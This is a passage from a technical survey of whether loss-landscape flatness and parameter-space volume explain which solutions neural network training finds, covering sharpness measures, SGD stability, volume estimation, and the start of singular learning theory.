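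Fisher-based sharpness uses the Fisher information matrix $G$, which measures how fast the network's predicted probabilities change as the weights move. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines this sharpness as $\mathrm{Tr}(G^{-1}H)$. At a minimum of the loss, a change of coordinates multiplies $G$ and $H$ by the same factors, which cancel, so the measure stays the same. The paper's experiments use a diagonal approximation that is only roughly invariant.

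Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) point out in *Flatness After All?* that rescaled copies aren't equally good when training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the example, the penalty is proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, so it is fifty times as high at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ as at $a = b = 1$. They measure flatness by the soft rank, $\mathrm{Tr}(H(H + \lambda I)^{-1})$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The soft rank is roughly the number of directions whose curvature is well above $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it is 0.995 at $a = b = 1$ and 0.9999 at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$.

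The soft rank is also directly related to performance on new data. Suppose the network's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and its errors are uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. Then, for large $n$, the expected gap between loss on new data from the training distribution and loss on $n$ training examples is the soft rank divided by $n$. Shoham and colleagues also stress that the right notion of flatness depends on the goal. If we wanted to recover the best weights rather than predict well, sharp solutions would be better, because high curvature leaves less uncertainty about the weights.

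One problem with these measures is that researchers often compute an approximation that lacks the invariance of the original. A classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, whose output doesn't change when the same amount is added to every score. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that such a shift also leaves exact relative flatness unchanged, but can make the usual approximation grow without bound. For two classes with weights 0 and $\log 2$ on a single feature equal to 1, the exact value is 0.107 and the approximation is 0.21. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the exact value the same but raises the approximation to 95. Opazo also trained networks to reduce the approximation and found that two copies of the same classifier moved towards different predictions. This matters because Han and colleagues (2025) used the approximation to test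 whether flatness causes networks to generalize after a long period of memorization.

A deeper problem with Fisher-based sharpness is that it can be the same for every solution. Under the conditions that Shoham and colleagues assume, $G$ and $H$ are the same matrix, so if that matrix is invertible, $\mathrm{Tr}(G^{-1}H)$ equals the number of weights. Ahmed and colleagues want to show that SGD spends more time near solutions with low Fisher-based sharpness, but in their derivation the probability of being near a solution depends only on $H$. They acknowledge that the Fisher correction matters between rescaled copies of a solution, but is negligible between distinct solutions, which are the ones we care about when comparing mechanisms, if their Fisher matrices are similar.

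### Whether SGD seeks flat solutions

*Flatness is a False Friend* notes that rescaling changes the gradient as well as the curvature, so gradient descent behaves differently on rescaled copies of a network. The ordinary Hessian may therefore help predict which solution training reaches, even if it is a poor indicator of what the network computes.

**Stability.** Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The distance shrinks only if $\lambda < 2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, this limit is 20. At $a = b = 1$ the factor is 0.8, so small errors shrink. At $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ the factor is about −9, so an error of 0.001 grows to more than 0.08 in two steps. With $\eta = 0.01$, the limit rises to 200 and gradient descent can settle at either point.

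Stability therefore limits how sharp a solution can be, but it does not select among solutions below that limit. Training often ends up near the limit. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, describe experiments in which the top eigenvalue hovered around $2/\eta$, a regime called the edge of stability. A larger step size does push training towards flatter solutions, but they only need to be flat enough for that step size to be stable, not as flat as possible.

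SGD computes each step from a small batch, which changes the condition for stability. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, study coherence, the degree to which the curvature from different training examples points in the same directions. Of two solutions with the same top eigenvalue, the more coherent one stays stable at larger step sizes. The paper connects coherence to simplicity using a two-layer ReLU network. If the network memorizes each example with a separate neuron, the examples share no directions of curvature, whereas a network that uses common features has high coherence.

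Training on batches can make SGD unstable at one solution and stable at another, even when the full loss has the same top eigenvalue at both. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, batches of 10, and a top eigenvalue of 1. If all examples depend on one shared weight, SGD is stable for step sizes up to 2. If the model memorizes each example with its own weight, each example's individual curvature has to be 1,000, because the full loss averages it over all 1,000 examples. A batch containing that example averages over only 10, so the curvature along its weight is 100 and the step size has to stay below 0.02. At step sizes between 0.02 and 2, SGD can therefore settle at the shared solution but not at the memorized one.

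But the advantage depends on holding the top eigenvalue fixed. If each example has a curvature of 1 in both solutions, the shared weight allows step sizes up to 2, while the separate weights allow up to 20. Whether stability favors common features over memorization therefore depends on how sharp the two solutions are, not just on coherence.

**Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM)**, introduced by Foret and colleagues in 2021, is designed to find flat solutions. At each step it moves a short distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. In a steep valley the gradient a little way uphill is much larger, so SAM makes a bigger correction. Near a minimum, in Chang and Khanna's approximation, SAM behaves like gradient descent on a surface with curvature $\lambda + \frac{\rho}{\alpha}\lambda^2$ instead of $\lambda$, where $\alpha$ is the size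 of the gradient. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho/\alpha = 0.1$, the ceiling on $\lambda$ falls from 20 to 10. They hold $\alpha$ fixed to simplify the mathematics, although the gradient changes during training. They also find that adding random noise to the weights leaves the ceiling unchanged and only speeds up the escape from unstable solutions.

**Gradient noise.** Batches also make the gradient fluctuate, and this can create a preference below the ceiling. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, start from earlier results that SGD with a small step size approximately minimizes

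$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}\|\nabla \ell_{\mathcal{B}}\|^2,$$

where $\nabla\ell_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the gradient of the loss on one batch. Among solutions with equal training loss, SGD therefore prefers the one where batch gradients are smallest on average. For gradient descent on the full dataset the extra term is zero at every minimum, so this preference disappears.

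The solution with the smallest fluctuations may not be the flattest. With squared loss and noisy labels, the trace of the Hessian adds up how sensitive each output is to the weights. The fluctuation adds up the same sensitivities after scaling each by the noise in that output's labels. SGD can therefore reduce the sensitivity of an output with noisy labels while increasing that of an output with clean labels.

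Xu and colleagues solve this exactly for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row. These networks have solutions with arbitrarily high sharpness, but minimizing the fluctuation selects the same sharpness regardless of the starting weights. This is the lowest possible sharpness only if the noise is equal and uncorrelated across outputs. For a network with two layers, two outputs and a target function that copies the input, equal noise gives a trace of 8, the minimum. If the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, their formula gives 18.7. In very deep networks, the same imbalance gives a trace about three times the minimum.

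They found that sharpness also rises with the imbalance in nonlinear networks, including a transformer. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent partway through training a linear network, the sharpening stopped. They suggest that language models have such an imbalance, because a word like "the" is much easier to predict than a noun. A fall in sharpness during training doesn't show that SGD prefers flatness, because SGD could be approaching a fixed level of sharpness and would raise sharpness if it started below that level. The theory covers small step sizes, so it doesn't explain the edge of stability, and large steps could still favor flatter solutions.

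SGD favors flat solutions only in some settings. The step size limits how sharp a solution can be, and noise in the data influences where SGD ends up below that limit.

### Whether flat solutions are simpler or generalize better

Minimizing sharpness provably gives a simple network in at least one setting. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (Gatmiry, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer that add up the outputs $\phi(\theta_j^\top x)$ of $m$ neurons. The networks are trained with label-noise SGD, which adds fresh random noise to the labels at every step. For certain functions $\phi$, such as $x^3 + \nu x$ with positive $\nu$, and a small enough step size, training reaches a zero-loss solution with the lowest possible Hessian trace. At that solution, all the neurons give the same output as each other on any given training input, so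 the whole layer has learned one feature.

Two neurons with $\phi(x) = x^3$ show why. Suppose their outputs must sum to 2 on a training input of length 1. If both neurons receive the value 1, the trace is 36. If one neuron produces the whole output, it receives $2^{1/3}$ and the trace is about 45. Splitting the output equally is flatter because $x^3$ gets steeper as $x$ grows.

The theorem requires linearly independent training inputs, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. With more examples, Gatmiry and colleagues observed the neurons collapsing into a few clusters rather than one. The theorem also determines the neurons' behavior only on the training inputs and their linear combinations. A weight component perpendicular to all of these affects neither the training loss nor its curvature, so favoring flatness leaves it at its initial value, and it can change the output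 on a new kind of input.

With logistic loss, the kind used in the corridor, a network can be extremely flat and still overfit. Qiao and Wang consider $n$ equally spaced inputs between −1 and 1 with any labels, even random ones. They construct a two-layer ReLU network that gives each input a score of size $\gamma$ with the correct sign, and prove that its top eigenvalue is at most a constant times $(n^2\gamma + 1)e^{-\gamma}$. For 100 inputs, ignoring the constant, the bound is about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ at $\gamma = 20$ and $3 \times 10^{-8}$ at $\gamma = 30$. The loss barely changes once the network is very confident, so a network that confidently memorizes noise looks flat. With squared loss in the same setting, every network that fits noisy labels exactly must be sharp.

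This is a counterexample to the claim that flatness is enough, but it doesn't show that gradient descent arrives at such networks. Qiao and Wang also prove that networks whose weights stay bounded can't overfit badly, and that under further assumptions flat solutions generalize nearly optimally between the leftmost and rightmost inputs whose correct label is uncertain.

Sharper networks are sometimes better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares image classifiers trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and SAM, using matched random seeds. It measures sharpness by relative flatness and two other quantities. The networks trained with these aids, even SAM, were often sharper, yet often generalized better and were more robust to corrupted images. Among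 networks trained without any aids, flatter ones had a smaller gap between training and test performance, but this pattern did not appear among those trained with augmentation and SAM. A correlation within one training recipe can therefore vanish or reverse when we compare recipes.

Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. They trained networks on artificial classification tasks and found that tighter boundaries between the classes made the solutions sharper, even when the networks generalized perfectly. This is good evidence that sharpness needn't mean memorization, but weaker evidence for the general proposal, because they interpret their results in terms of complexity without measuring it separately for their image classifiers.

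Confidence may also explain some of the difference. *Flatness is a False Friend* argues that shrinking the weights should increase Hessian-based sharpness. A simple reason is that smaller weights make a network less confident, and the logistic loss is more curved where the network is less confident. So a regularized network could be sharper than an unregularized one even if both use the same mechanism.

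### Two mechanisms with the same curvature

The corridor gives a direct test of whether flatness can rank mechanisms. The training loss depends on the weights only through the score $m = kw + b$, and its Hessian is

$$H = p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} k^2 & k \\ k & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

When $k = 2$, the weights $w = 3$, $b = 0$ produce the strategy "go to the coin", and $w = 0$, $b = 6$ produce "move right". Both give $m = 6$, a loss of 0.0025 and a top eigenvalue of 0.0123. The loss surface around one is an exact copy of the surface around the other, so the trace, the worst-case sharpness and the soft rank are also equal. The same holds for any $k$, so none of these measures can predict that gradient descent reliably finds "go to the coin" when $k = 2$ and "move right" when $k = 1/2$.

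Fisher-based sharpness is no more useful here. $G$ equals $H$, which has no inverse. If we leave out the flat direction, the measure is 1 at every solution, so it can't distinguish between them.

Relative flatness ranks the two rules correctly if we count $b$ as a weight on a constant input. It multiplies the trace by $w^2 + b^2$. For $k = 2$ and a score of 6, the minimum of $w^2 + b^2$ is 7.2 for "go to the coin" and 11.25 for "move right". For $k = 1/2$, it is 45 for "go to the coin" and 28.8 for "move right". The curvature is the same for both rules, so the ranking depends only on the size of the weights, and an ordinary preference for small weights would have given the same result.

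In larger networks, two mechanisms can differ in flatness. When a network fits its data exactly under squared loss, the Hessian measures how sensitive the output is to each weight, averaged over the training inputs. The clock and pizza algorithms, for example, might well differ in this sensitivity. Such a difference would still describe behavior near the training inputs, so researchers would need separate evidence that it accompanies a difference out of distribution.

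The firmest prediction from flatness is that gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can't settle on a mechanism if even its flattest version has a top eigenvalue above $2/\eta$. Testing this requires searching all the weight settings that implement the mechanism, since a single trained example may be unusually sharp. When two mechanisms both have versions below the limit, gradient descent can be stable at either, and which one training finds depends on the starting weights, the noise and the path.

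## Volume: how much of parameter space a solution occupies

Gradient descent can be stable at two mechanisms and still find one far more often, perhaps because that one takes up more of parameter space. This is the idea behind the *volume hypothesis*, which claims that training finds solutions that generalize because they take up most of the low-loss region. Only part of this claim matters for comparing mechanisms, namely that training favors whichever solutions take up more space, whether or not they generalize.

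Ordinary volume counts all parts of parameter space equally, but it is often infinite. In the corridor network, raising $w$ by any amount and lowering $b$ by $k$ times as much leaves the training loss unchanged, so the low-loss region never ends. Researchers therefore often define a region's volume as the probability that an untrained network falls inside it, given the distribution of starting weights, which is usually normal (Gaussian). The *local volume* of a solution is the probability of falling in the region around it where the network still behaves in much the same way.

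The architecture's bias of about 70 to 30 in the corridor is a ratio of volumes under this measure. Volume therefore ranks the two rules correctly for both values of $k$, which curvature could not do. But it understates the size of the preference, because gradient descent finds the favored rule every time.

### How literally to take the hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, separate several versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability density of ending at weights $\theta$ is

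$$p(\theta) \propto \rho(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)},$$

where $\rho$ is the density before training (the prior) and $L$ is the training loss. Two solutions with the same loss and the same prior density are then equally likely. One mechanism can be more common than another only if it has more such solutions, and the optimizer's sole job is to bring the loss down.

Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. The reason can be seen with a single weight. Suppose its initial value has a standard deviation of 1 and the loss is $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 100\,\theta^2$. The posterior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1. Gradient descent with small steps multiplies the initial spread by $e^{-100t}$, where $t$ is the sum of the step sizes, so the spread soon falls far below 0.1 and keeps falling.

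The right kind of noise can keep the runs spread out. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like a posterior sampler if its noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point. It would then end up in each minimum with probability proportional to that minimum's Bayesian evidence, which is higher for minima with lower loss and more volume. In practice, the noise is stronger in steep directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size keeps moving around an optimum, and that one can tune its settings so that the distribution of points it visits approximates the posterior. But that analysis covers only the area around one optimum, not which optimum SGD reaches. Even a correct sampler would need unrealistically long runs to visit distant regions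 in the right proportions.

A weaker version concerns only the choice between basins, or separate low-loss regions. The chance of ending in a basin is proportional to its volume under the prior, however unevenly training distributes its runs inside. Scherlis and Belrose also give a formula that works for any two regions $A$ and $B$:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \log\frac{\bar f_t(A)}{\bar f_t(B)}.$$

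Here $P$ is the probability that training ends in the region, $\mu_0$ is the region's volume under the starting distribution, and $\bar f_t$ is the average factor by which training has raised the density there. The last term in the equation is zero before training. Under the strong hypothesis, it is also zero at the end if the two regions have equal loss. A weaker claim is that it stays smaller than the volume term.

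Even the modest claim fails in the corridor, because with $k = 2$ the volume term is $\log(0.705/0.295)$, or about 0.87, while the last term grows without limit as training continues.

### Sharper but larger

Local volume depends on every eigenvalue of the Hessian. If the loss may rise by at most $\epsilon$, the weights can move a distance of $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda_i}$ along the direction with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. With two weights, the permitted region is an ellipse with area $2\pi\epsilon/\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}$. A solution with eigenvalues 100 and 0.01 has an area of $2\pi\epsilon$, and one with eigenvalues 4 and 4 has an area of $\pi\epsilon/2$. The first solution is 25 times as sharp by its top eigenvalue and has 12.5 times the trace, but it has four times the volume because its second direction is so flat.

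In high dimensions, small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. If a network has a million weights and one solution is 1% wider than another in every direction, the wider solution's volume is $1.01^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times as large, a number with more than 4,300 digits. If the chance of training finding a solution is even roughly proportional to its volume, training should almost never find the smaller one. But a 1% error in the measured width in every direction would distort the volume estimate about as much.

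### Measuring the region around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose start with a trained network, which they call the anchor, and look at how far its weights can move before its behavior changes. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum p \log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the anchor's probability for each possible output and $q$ is the altered network's. They average this over a sample of inputs and usually set the tolerance at 0.01 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Changing a 50:50 prediction to 57:43 uses up about that much. The neighborhood then consists of all points that a straight line from the anchor can reach without exceeding the tolerance. (There are other definitions. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) measures how much room there is for other solutions at a fixed distance from a trained network.)

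For ordinary volume, the simplest estimator works like this:

1. Draw a random direction $u$ in the space of all $n$ weights.
2. Move from the anchor in that direction and find the radius $r(u)$ at which the divergence reaches the tolerance.
3. Repeat for many directions, average $r(u)^n$, and multiply by the volume of a ball with radius 1.

With a Gaussian measure, an integral of the Gaussian density along each ray replaces $r(u)^n$.

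The average over all directions gives the exact volume, but an estimate from any feasible sample is almost certain to be far too small. Suppose the neighborhood is an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half of radius 1 and half of radius 10. Its volume is $10^{500}$ times that of the unit ball. A random direction mixes all the axes about equally, so the narrow axes limit its radius to about $1/\sqrt{0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.01}$, or 1.41. The estimated volume ratio is then $1.41^{1000}$, which is only about $10^{148}$. The missing 350 orders of magnitude come from directions that lie almost entirely along the wide axes, which are too rare to appear in any practical sample.

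Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample the wide directions more often and correct for this. They multiply each random direction $u$ by a matrix $P$, called a preconditioner, to get $v = Pu$. They then measure the radius $r$ along $v$ and divide $r^n$ by $|v|^n$. If $P$ has determinant 1, this leaves the true average unchanged. For an ellipsoid, choosing $P$ proportional to $H^{-1/2}$ makes every sample return the exact volume. For large networks, they build $P$ from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores, which roughly indicate how steep the loss is along each weight.

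A bad preconditioner often gives an estimate that is too small but rarely one that is too large, because the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of $10^m$ is at most $10^{-m}$. The preconditioner that gives the largest estimate is therefore the best one, but even that estimate may be too small, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear by how much. To their surprise, preconditioning with the full matrix of second derivatives barely helped on a network with 4,810 weights, while using only its diagonal helped a lot. They also found that the estimate nearly equals the largest single sample, so comparing two networks amounts to comparing the widest direction found for each.

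### A language model and a poisoned image classifier

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, a random draw from the starting distribution has about a 1 in $10^{3.6 \times 10^8}$ chance of giving a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. Either the estimate is still much too low, or the starting distribution gives very little probability to weights like those that training produced. Local volume fell throughout training, as expected if learning more requires the weights to be set more exactly.

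To compare a good solution with a bad one, they trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one copy by adding a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. This copy still fit the ordinary training images but did worse on new ones. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without preconditioning. Its volume was smaller even when they measured behavior only on the clean training images, where the two networks' answers were indistinguishable. So local volume can reveal a difference in the weights that doesn't show up in accuracy on those images.

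For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the clean network's only at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network's performance on the poison and validation images began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose attribute this to poisoning at first holding the network back, so that it had learned less. If so, local volume reflects how much a network has learned as well as how well it generalizes, and comparing networks at different stages of training can give the wrong answer.

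The result also depends less on the tolerance than one might fear. Between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ nats, the volume shrank at about the rate expected for a quadratic bowl, in proportion to $\epsilon^{n/2}$. (The local learning coefficient is the exponent of this shrinkage as the tolerance goes to zero.)

### Guessing weights until they fit

To test whether training follows volume, we need to compare trained networks with random networks that fit the same data, because local volumes alone can't show this. The most literal way to find such random networks is "guess and check", which means drawing random weights until a network gets every training example right.

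In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks by guess and check and by several other methods that don't use gradients. These networks generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent, so the researchers concluded that the shape of the loss landscape explains generalization without any special bias in the optimizer. Peleg and Hein found that the study's starting weights were too large. With standard starting weights, SGD generalized much better than guess and check. The change didn't affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications.

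Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fit the training data perfectly, but further training improved their accuracy on new images in almost all cases. Solutions that generalize well therefore took up only a small share of the fitting region, and SGD moved towards them. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for 16 training images, but guess and check can't handle many more. A random labeling matches 16 yes-or-no labels with probability $1/2^{16}$ (1 in 65,536), and each extra example roughly halves the chance. The odds are somewhat different for real networks, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

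### SGD as an approximate Bayesian sampler

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) got to 10,000 training images by calculating the posterior instead of guessing. As a network with random parameters becomes infinitely wide, its outputs follow a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose posterior has an exact formula. The paper used this posterior as an approximation for networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. It identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. The researchers then trained the network a million times by SGD, drew a million samples from the posterior, and counted how often each function appeared.

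SGD and posterior sampling produced closely matching lists of functions. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the total in both cases, and their frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and slightly lower, 1.61%, for the posterior samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and with other optimizers. They conclude that the bias comes mainly from the architecture, with smaller effects from the optimizer and its settings.

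The agreement is real, but the figure of $10^{30}$ makes it look more surprising than it is. Both methods got over 98% of the labels right, so the common functions differ only on a few hard images. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so if SGD and the posterior get each image wrong about equally often, the frequencies of whole functions will match too. The agreement is then between about a hundred error rates, one per image, most of them close to zero.

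Peleg and Hein object that the calculation assumes infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. The calculation also differs from guess and check because, in the main comparison, the posterior required outputs near +1 or −1 on the training images, whereas guess and check accepts any output with the right sign. The stricter condition rules out networks that only just fit, which may partly explain why the random networks did so well.

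### Whether more data closes the gap

Other researchers have borrowed sampling methods from physics, where the logarithm of a volume is called entropy. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treated the weights like the positions of particles and estimated how much of parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In several tasks, typical low-loss networks did at least as well as those trained by SGD. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one example disappeared once the network was wide enough.

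Pakman and colleagues suggest that Yang's results differ from Peleg and Hein's because Yang used much more data. Pakman's group used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which takes a random walk through networks with weights of ±1, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and steers away from combinations it has visited often. When the walk visits all combinations about equally, how strongly it had to steer away from each one gives the number of networks with that combination. The longest run took almost four weeks.

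The gap between typical fitting networks and trained ones was smaller with 600 training images than with 30 for all three architectures and both datasets. The range of test accuracies among fitting networks also narrowed, so more of the fitting networks performed alike. This does support the idea that volume matters more as data accumulate, but there are reasons for caution:

- The decline wasn't steady. Between 300 and 600 images, the gap grew in four of the twelve comparisons.
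- With 600 images, gradient training was still ahead by between 5 and 14 percentage points.
- A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods improve. On handwritten digits, the base network's typical error was 1.7 times that of full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times with 600. On clothing images this ratio did fall.

Full-batch gradient descent beat SGD in 16 of the 18 settings, so the advantage over random sampling seems to come from following the gradient or from where training starts, rather than from the noise in small batches.

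Networks found by gradient training can differ internally from typical low-loss networks even when both are equally accurate. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares two kinds of network that generalize equally well on modular arithmetic. One kind is typical of the low-loss region by volume, and the other comes from AdamW, a variant of Adam. After both kinds had memorized new, noisy data, the typical networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks dropped to about 75%. The typical networks also had weight matrices of higher effective rank, meaning they spread their computation over more dimensions.

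### Wide and deep networks in theory

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that the volume hypothesis fails in one limit and holds in another. The task is to recover a matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. A 5×5 matrix has 25 unknown entries, so many matrices fit a set of 15 measurements. The true matrix has low rank, so its rows are combinations of just a few patterns. The network represents its answer as a product of weight matrices, $W = W_d \cdots W_2 W_1$, and it generalizes well if its answer also gives the right values for weighted sums that weren't measured.

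If the layers are very wide, the entries of a random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so knowing 15 combinations of them gives no information about the other ten. Guess and check then does no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. For Gaussian weights, its advantage over such a random draw shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$. Gradient descent provably succeeds in some of the same cases, so its bias is essential there.

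With very many layers, the random product is almost always close to a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of a single pattern. When the true matrix also has rank one, fitting the measurements is enough to recover it, with a chance of failure that falls in proportion to 1/depth. The proof assumes a linear network and a prior that keeps the product at a fixed size. The result also depends on the architecture suiting the task, because volume favors rank one whatever the true matrix is.

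The result for wide networks fits the experiments. Peleg and Hein found that width helped SGD but not random sampling, and the advantage Yang found for random networks shrank with width. In Pakman's experiments, SGD's lead at 300 and 600 images was larger in the wider network on both datasets. The result for deep networks conflicts with Peleg and Hein's finding that depth made random image classifiers worse. Large modern networks are both wide and deep, and neither theorem shows which effect is stronger.

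### Good solutions that are small and sharp

A solution that generalizes well can occupy less volume than one that generalizes poorly. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data and measured all their volumes on the same small dataset. A network trained on all 60,000 handwritten digits also fits any 60 of them, but its low-loss region, measured by the loss on those 60, was much smaller than that of a network trained on the 60 alone. The network trained on all the digits classified 97.7% of new digits correctly, compared with 67.5% for networks trained on only 60.

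So the best solutions can be sharp and small. Fan and colleagues see this as evidence for the usual claim that gradient descent finds large solutions, but against the usual claim that large solutions generalize well. Adding data rules out the large solutions that fit only the old data, and a formerly small solution becomes the largest one left. For a fixed dataset, however, sharpness-aware minimization and small batches both led to larger volumes and better accuracy, which matches the usual pattern.

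In the poisoning experiments, poisoned networks had a smaller volume than clean ones, partly because they had more to fit. Networks trained on extra *correct* examples also had a smaller volume, because they too had to satisfy more constraints, which left less room for the weights to move. Mislabeled examples reduced the volume more than correct ones did, and adding about 3% of them was enough to make a noticeable difference.

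In two tasks, modular arithmetic and sorting points on a spiral, training sometimes found solutions that took up less of parameter space than those from larger datasets, though Fan and colleagues' measurements varied about as much between random seeds as between datasets. They suggest that many small solutions could together take up more of it than a few large ones, and they may be right. But if the number of solutions matters as much as their size, measuring one solution at a time can neither confirm nor refute the volume hypothesis.

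The same problem arises for grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and learns to generalize only much later. Fan and colleagues trained networks on modular arithmetic for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500. Training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose dramatically, but local volume steadily shrank, so a ranking by local volume would have put the memorizing network first. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* surveys the whole low-loss region and reaches the opposite ranking, with an especially strong high-entropy advantage for networks that generalize. Both findings could be right if generalizing solutions each occupy little volume but are very numerous, or if the estimates around single networks miss most of their volume, but nobody has yet shown which explanation is correct.

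### Ranking two known mechanisms by volume

To predict from volume which of two known mechanisms training will find, we have to draw the boundary between them using inputs on which they behave differently. In the corridor, the two solutions with identical curvature, $(w, b) = (3, 0)$ and $(0, 6)$, give the same score on every training input. The KL divergence on those inputs depends only on the score, so both solutions have the same neighborhood, a strip of parameter space that contains them both. Their local volumes are therefore equal under any measure. The 70:30 split appears only when we divide the networks that fit the training data by what they do with the coin on the left.

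We also have to add up the volume of all the solutions that use each mechanism. For modular addition, the total includes solutions for every set of frequencies a clock or pizza network could use, along with their reordered and rescaled copies. If one mechanism can use twice as many sets of frequencies as the other, its total volume is twice as large, even if the individual solutions are the same size.

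Predicting a moderate preference also requires very precise volume estimates. A preference of 70 to 30 is a difference of about 0.37 in the base-10 logarithm of volume, whereas these logarithms run to millions for Scherlis and Belrose's image classifier. With 3.4 million weights, overestimating every radius by one part in a million multiplies the volume by 30. At that size, comparing volumes could only support a prediction that one mechanism almost never occurs. Predicting moderate odds requires networks small enough for guess and check or the Wang–Landau algorithm.

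Even an exact volume ratio has to be checked against how often each mechanism appears over many training runs. The log odds from volume and the log odds from frequency differ by the density term in Scherlis and Belrose's formula. This term is the part of the preference that comes from training, and it could favor a mechanism with a small volume. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the region of all starting weights from which training arrives at a given behavior. Its volume would be the probability of that behavior, including the effect of gradient descent.

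## The local learning coefficient: how volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens

The volume around a trained network depends on how much extra loss we tolerate, and in a large network it is too extreme to estimate precisely. *Singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead studies how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero. The exponent of this shrinkage is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). Watanabe proved that the LLC governs which solutions Bayesian learning prefers once there is enough data, but nobody has proved the same for gradient descent.

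### Why the number of weights misleads

Classical statistics mostly deals with *regular* models, in which different weights always give different predictions and the loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. The region where the loss rises by at most $\epsilon$ is then an ellipsoid, and with $d$ weights its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$. Each weight adds 1/2 to the exponent, so the number of weights is a sensible measure of complexity.

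Neural networks are *singular*, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. In Levine's example, a column of zeros in one weight matrix lets the matching row of the previous matrix take any value. Changing that row does not affect the loss, so the Hessian has zero eigenvalues and the ellipsoid formula no longer gives a finite volume.

Suppose, for example, that a ReLU neuron has ten input weights, no offset and one output weight, and that the loss is lowest when the neuron outputs zero. If the output weight is zero and the input weights are not, only the output weight has to stay near zero, and the exponent is 1/2. The exponent is 5 if instead the input weights are all zero and the output weight is not, because ten weights then have to stay near zero. The neuron computes the same function in both cases, but tightening the tolerance by a factor of 100 shrinks the first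 region by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of $10^{10}$.

### Exponents for three small losses

For the loss $w^2$, the weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form the interval $|w| \le \epsilon^{1/2}$, which has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. For $w^4$ the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. When the tolerance falls from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$, the first interval shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0002 and the second only from 0.2 to 0.02.

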